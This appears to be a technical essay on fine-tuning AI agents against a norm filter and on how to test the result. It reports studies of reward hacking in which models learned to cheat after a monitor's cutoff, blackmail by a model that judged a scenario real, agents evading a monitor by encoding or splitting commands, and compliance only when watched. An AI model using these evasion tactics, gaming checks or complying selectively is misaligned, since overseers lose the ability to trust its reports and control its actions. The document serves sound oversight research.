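Critique-and-revise has no penalty to avoid, but the policy can still learn its teacher's mistakes. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. The policy keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the better behavior that the teacher only approximates.

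To measure it, the researchers used three models: an oracle that represented ideal behavior, a teacher that learned from the oracle's answers, and a student that learned from the teacher's. They could then track the student's distance from the teacher, which training reduces, separately from the student's distance from the oracle, which is what matters. In the email example, the oracle would be a perfectly discreet colleague, the teacher the critic and rewriter together, and the student the agent.

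Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. Generating new answers during training largely prevented it, and the researchers identify the diversity of the data as the main reason. They also found a warning sign that requires no oracle. Training error normally falls as a power law in the number of steps, and a departure from that curve indicated that hacking had begun. Developers who train for many passes on one stored set of rewritten actions run the same risk, so they should collect new situations and new rewrites as training goes on.

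New data does not fully solve the problem. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, studied token-by-token correction of students' own answers, as in OPSA. On mathematics problems, some students began repeating a single sentence. After enough repetitions the teacher also predicted more repetition, so the two models' predictions matched almost perfectly even though the answer was worthless. The share of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. When the researchers gave the teacher the start of a loop, it continued the loop 93% of the time.

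The remedy was to concentrate training on the tokens where student and teacher disagree most. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the most disagreement raised one student's accuracy from 6.9% to 14.6%, while training on the 60% with the least raised it only to 7.2%. The full method, which also trains the student on tokens that the teacher favors but the student almost never produces, reached about 20%.

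Nobody has looked for this problem in training on norms, but it could plausibly arise there. Once a draft email has told the client about Maria's illness, a sentence wishing her a quick recovery follows naturally, and a teacher that judges one token at a time may well approve it. A critic that checks the finished email against the norm would still flag it, so token-by-token correction is safer when developers also check the complete action.

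## Whether to keep the filter after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, developers can drop the filter, keep it, or replace it with a norm model that wasn't used in training. The choice depends on which violations the policy still commits. Fine-tuning mostly removes the violations that the filter catches, but not those it misses.

### What gets past each arrangement

In the earlier worked example, where the filter catches 80% of violations, perfect training on the approved actions cuts norm-breaking proposals from 20% to 5%. Suppose training achieves only 60% of that reduction, leaving the rate at 11%. The table shows the share of violations among the actions that take effect, assuming each replacement filter is as accurate as the original.

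| Arrangement | Before training (%) | Partly trained (%) | Perfectly trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Same filter | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Different filter, unrelated mistakes | 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Different filter, strongly shared mistakes | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

If the same filter stays on, training doesn't change what gets through, but the share of proposals the filter blocks falls from 20% before training to 8% after partial training and zero after perfect training. This saves retries, and the trained policy does less harm if the filter fails. However, the filter catches only 58% of the partly trained policy's violations, down from 80% before training. It catches none of the perfectly trained policy's violations, so a second round of training on the same verdicts changes nothing.

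A drop in the filter's alarm rate is therefore poor evidence that the agent's conduct has improved. In the partly trained case, alarms fall by 60% but violations fall by only 45%. When developers in the earlier example trained on the best of eight approved actions, violations rose to 34%, and the filter would have flagged none of them.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found a gap of this kind in real training runs. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems, each with one visible test and some hidden ones. The model could cheat by writing code that just returned the answer the visible test expected. Because this cheat requires no working out, a monitor cut off the model's reasoning early and checked whether it had already settled on its final answer. If it had, its reward was reduced.

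Six runs used two versions of this monitor, and all ended with a median suspicion score of zero. The hidden tests revealed cheating in 9% to 16% of answers in three runs, and in 88% to 94% in the other three. Runs with the same version differed only in random seed. The models that cheated most had learned to start with generic planning and to settle on the cheat only after the point where the monitor cut them off.

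This case is extreme because the monitor measured timing rather than cheating, and the penalty always favored delay. Training only on approved actions applies less pressure. Still, a separate test of behavior easily distinguished the two groups of runs, while the monitor's median score could not.

### How different the other filter has to be

The last row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.56 between the two filters' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this figure for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the task of picking the better of two replies. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. At that correlation, a replacement filter would miss about 65% of the violations that the original missed, compared with 20% if their errors were unrelated.

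Buying the second filter from another company may not help much. Error correlations averaged 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture shared more errors, so the effect of the provider is unsettled. It also found that accurate models shared more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

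A weaker model can therefore add information that another strong one cannot. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Six leading judges gave as much information as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. However, the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a small norm model is more useful alongside a strong one than in place of it.

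A policy can also learn habits that mislead judges it never trained under, as happened in the experiment by Wong and colleagues. This may be partly because the model learned to make its cheats look legitimate. When training included a judge, the share of cheats followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. An email agent could similarly learn to add that a colleague had agreed to a disclosure. A held-out norm model might be harder to mislead in this way if it is given the action and the relevant records but not the agent's account of them.

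### Training on a check or saving it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an argument for keeping a check out of training. Suppose 10% of training recipes produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of the well-behaved models and 10% of the others. If developers use the test only at the end and discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being well behaved. If they train against the test, and a small change is enough to make a bad model pass while it remains bad, that chance is probably still about 10%.

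*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training against a test can also make good models more common. If it raised their share from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless, a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being well behaved, compared with 50% if the test had been kept out of training. Training against the test is better when the increase in the share of good models outweighs the damage to the test.

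Both arguments favor having two norm filters. Developers can train the policy on one filter's verdicts and save the other for checking. In the example, a saved test with the first test's original quality would raise the chance from 60% to 93%, provided the two tests' mistakes were independent.

### Cost, delay and changing a norm

Dropping the filter removes the computation and delay it adds, which matters most for small agents that run on a phone or laptop. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that break a rule after a correct earlier decision appears in their context. Distillation corrected this without adding anything to run on the device. The trained agents were safe in nearly all new cases of familiar kinds, and they did not achieve this by refusing everything. The correction carried over to two unfamiliar kinds of case in three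 of the five agents tested individually, so dropping the filter would have been a mistake for the other two agents.

Keeping either filter takes extra computation because another model has to judge the agent's actions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computation in some of the company's launches. To save computation, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a full review. It also runs some reviews in the background so that users don't wait. Background review suits a held-out norm model that measures the policy's conduct, but it comes too late to block an action such as sending an email.

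Like the filter in Claude Code, the gpt-oss-safeguard models follow written rules, so an edited rule takes effect immediately. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can be more accurate, but developers have to retrain them whenever the rules change, as they would a fine-tuned agent.

Keeping the filter only partly solves this problem. If Maria's firm adds a prohibition, the filter can enforce it immediately by blocking any proposed action that violates it. But if the firm decides to let the agent discuss Maria's treatment with her insurer, deleting the old rule from the filter won't make the policy start proposing such emails.

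### The case for making violations impossible

In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) give a seven-premise argument that for some norms developers shouldn't rely on the policy's training at all. In their main example, which resembles Maria's case, an agent negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose the private messages it handles.

1. Alignment training shapes a policy by rewarding and penalizing behavior, and only behavior that somebody or something scores.
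2. A reward can teach a norm only as a price, a cost that the agent weighs against what it would gain. The agent will therefore break the norm whenever the gain is larger.
3. Training charges the price only for violations that the scoring notices. An agent that complies everywhere and one that complies only where a violation would be noticed pay the same price, namely nothing.
4. Training also rewards finished tasks, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation will finish the task. In those cases the selectively compliant agent earns more, so training favors it.
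5. Deployed agents mostly act without being scored, can often tell whether a violation would be noticed, and meet larger gains than any in their training.
6. Some norms, such as keeping confidences, should hold however much the agent's task would benefit from a violation. They may still give way to other norms, for example when a private message reveals a threat to someone's safety.
7. Relying on an agent to follow these norms requires evidence of what it does when nobody would notice, and no such evidence is currently available.

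Baum and colleagues conclude that developers must remove the forbidden actions from the agent's options. For example, an agent without access to a file can't read it, even if it would gain by doing so.

Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Newer Claude models reportedly score zero on this evaluation, but Baum and colleagues reply that such a score measures conduct only where violations would be noticed.

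The part about penalties does not apply to training on approved actions alone. Baum and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, does not penalize violations. Rejection sampling, GALAD's weighting and critique-and-revise all work by imitation, so a policy trained this way has not learned to treat a norm as something it can break by accepting a penalty. They add that the point about undetected conduct still applies. A set of approved actions does not show what the policy will do where the filter would detect nothing.

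The fourth premise can hold again even without penalties. Yu kept only runs that passed the filter and completed the task. That rule admits runs in which the agent succeeds through a violation the filter misses, but excludes runs in which the agent honestly gives up. Developers could reduce this pressure by also keeping runs in which the agent stops and explains why it can't finish properly. If reinforcement learning with penalties follows the fine-tuning, the whole argument applies again.

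### How well the argument holds up

Training on Anthropic's advice data nearly eliminated unethical behavior in honeypots, even though the data included no honeypots. This is the best evidence against the view that training covers only the cases somebody checked. Baum and colleagues would point out that an agent that follows principles only when it expects to be noticed could pass the same tests. But that objection applies to any test result, so it gives no reason to think that this agent complies selectively.

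The training data don't determine whether a policy trained by imitation will always comply or comply only when it believes it is being watched. That depends on what kinds of policy training tends to find. Baum and colleagues see considerations on both sides. Always complying is simpler, because the policy doesn't have to estimate who is watching, but pretrained models can already recognize tests and could easily use that ability to comply selectively. Tests in which the agent believes nobody is watching are still worth running. A violation in such a test reveals selective compliance, while good conduct counts in the agent's favor only if it didn't recognize the test.

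Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations instead of relying on its behavior. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used probes for unwanted concepts to train models of up to 32 billion parameters. When training could directly alter a model's activations to lower a probe's score, that probe became much less reliable, though a new probe fitted to the trained model could usually still detect the concept. When the score affected training only indirectly, for instance as part of the reward, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

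This is encouraging for norm filters, whose verdicts usually affect training only from outside. But the probes that Wong and colleagues used as penalties deteriorated under the same condition, so developers can't assume a probe will keep working. Baum and colleagues raise a further difficulty. Developers fit and check probes with labeled examples, and the labels come from behavior somebody observed. A refitted probe can help find known kinds of violation, but it can't rule out other kinds.

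The proposed remedy is also limited, because many norms are too open-ended to enforce by removing options. Baum and colleagues suggest a gate that holds any message to a recipient the user hasn't authorized. This would keep a confidential file from a stranger, but it wouldn't help Maria, because the client is a legitimate recipient and the disclosure is one sentence in an otherwise proper reply. Baum and colleagues accept that blocking can only approximate the norm in such cases, and that norms against misleading framing or some kinds of manipulation may have to depend on the agent's dispositions, under continued oversight. Most of the norms that a learned filter handles, such as politeness and discretion, are more like these than like rules about file access.

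Agents may look for ways around a learned filter that blocks their actions. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment that gave ten production agents ordinary tasks requiring an operation that a monitor prohibited. Whenever an agent stopped, it was told only to continue. All ten tried to evade the monitor on some tasks, and nine succeeded at least once. They encoded commands, split them across several calls or passed them to other agents. If the same filter runs during training that rewards finished tasks, the policy gets practice at finding the filter's gaps. This is another reason to use separate filters to enforce the norms and select the data.

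### Leaving the first proposal untrained

A proposal from July 2025 called "add, don't replace" would preserve the filter's view of misbehavior by training only what happens after a flag. Suppose the filter flags 5% of an agent's actions. Developers ask the agent to try again without the misbehavior, and train the second attempt to satisfy the filter. They exclude the first attempt from the training loss, which becomes

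−ln πθ(b | s, a, flag)

where s is the situation, a is the flagged action and b is the correction. Critique-and-revise minimizes −ln πθ(b | s), which teaches the policy to produce the correction straight away. Here the policy should go on making the same first proposals, and the filter should go on flagging about 5% of them. Users get the corrected action, and developers know which runs deserve a closer look.

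The paper acknowledges that training the correction may also change the agent's first proposal. It argues that developers would notice because the filter would flag fewer proposals. They could then put the new training in a small set of added weights that they switch on only for the correction. But they could not tell from a falling flag rate whether the agent was behaving better or just getting past the filter, so using separate weights from the start seems safer.

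With this design, the policy doesn't internalize the filter's norms, so if the filter fails, the agent behaves as badly as it did before training. The proposal therefore suits services where the developer controls the whole system and can stop the agent when the filter is unavailable, but not models that other people will run on their own hardware. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) tests another way to use a monitor without teaching the policy to pass it. Its method, GRAFT, uses the monitor's verdicts to control where in the model a behavior is learned, rather than whether the model learns it. Developers can then remove the unwanted behavior, including instances that the monitor would have missed. Unlike "add, don't replace", this could leave a policy that behaves better without a filter,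 though nobody has yet tried it with social norms.

### A practical evaluation

Developers who fine-tune on a filter's verdicts can check the result with a held-out norm model, human reviewers and tests with the filter off.

1. Before training, they choose a norm model with a different base model and different training data. They keep its verdicts out of data selection and out of the choice between versions of the policy. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) follows this practice, with one judge for training and three other monitors for evaluating the selected model.
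2. People label a few hundred of the original policy's actions. The labels show how often each norm model is wrong and how often both miss the same violation.
3. After training, the developers run the new policy in a simulated environment with the filter off and without any sign of one, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task.
4. Both norm models judge the recorded actions afterward, and people review a random sample of those that the training filter approves.

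Human review is needed both before and after training, because accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't replace a test on the trained policy's outputs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point. Reviewers should concentrate on approved actions, where most of the remaining violations are. If 5% of approved actions break a norm, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. At 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires about 430 reviews before training and 430 after. Actions that only the held-out model flags should get an additional review, since they are the most likely place to find the training filter's mistakes.

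In the worked example, successful training leaves the share of violations among approved actions at 5%. A rise in that share means the policy has moved toward the filter's mistakes. The held-out model should also flag fewer proposals, though not zero. If its mistakes are unrelated to the training filter's, it would flag 20% of the original policy's proposals, 13% of the partly trained policy's and 9% of the perfectly trained one's. In the best-of-eight case, it would flag 31% while the training filter flagged nothing.

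The held-out model also stops being an independent check if developers run it before every release and adjust the training until it no longer flags the policy's actions. They then need a new held-out model, chosen and tested in the same way, and a fresh set of human labels that nobody has used to tune the policy.
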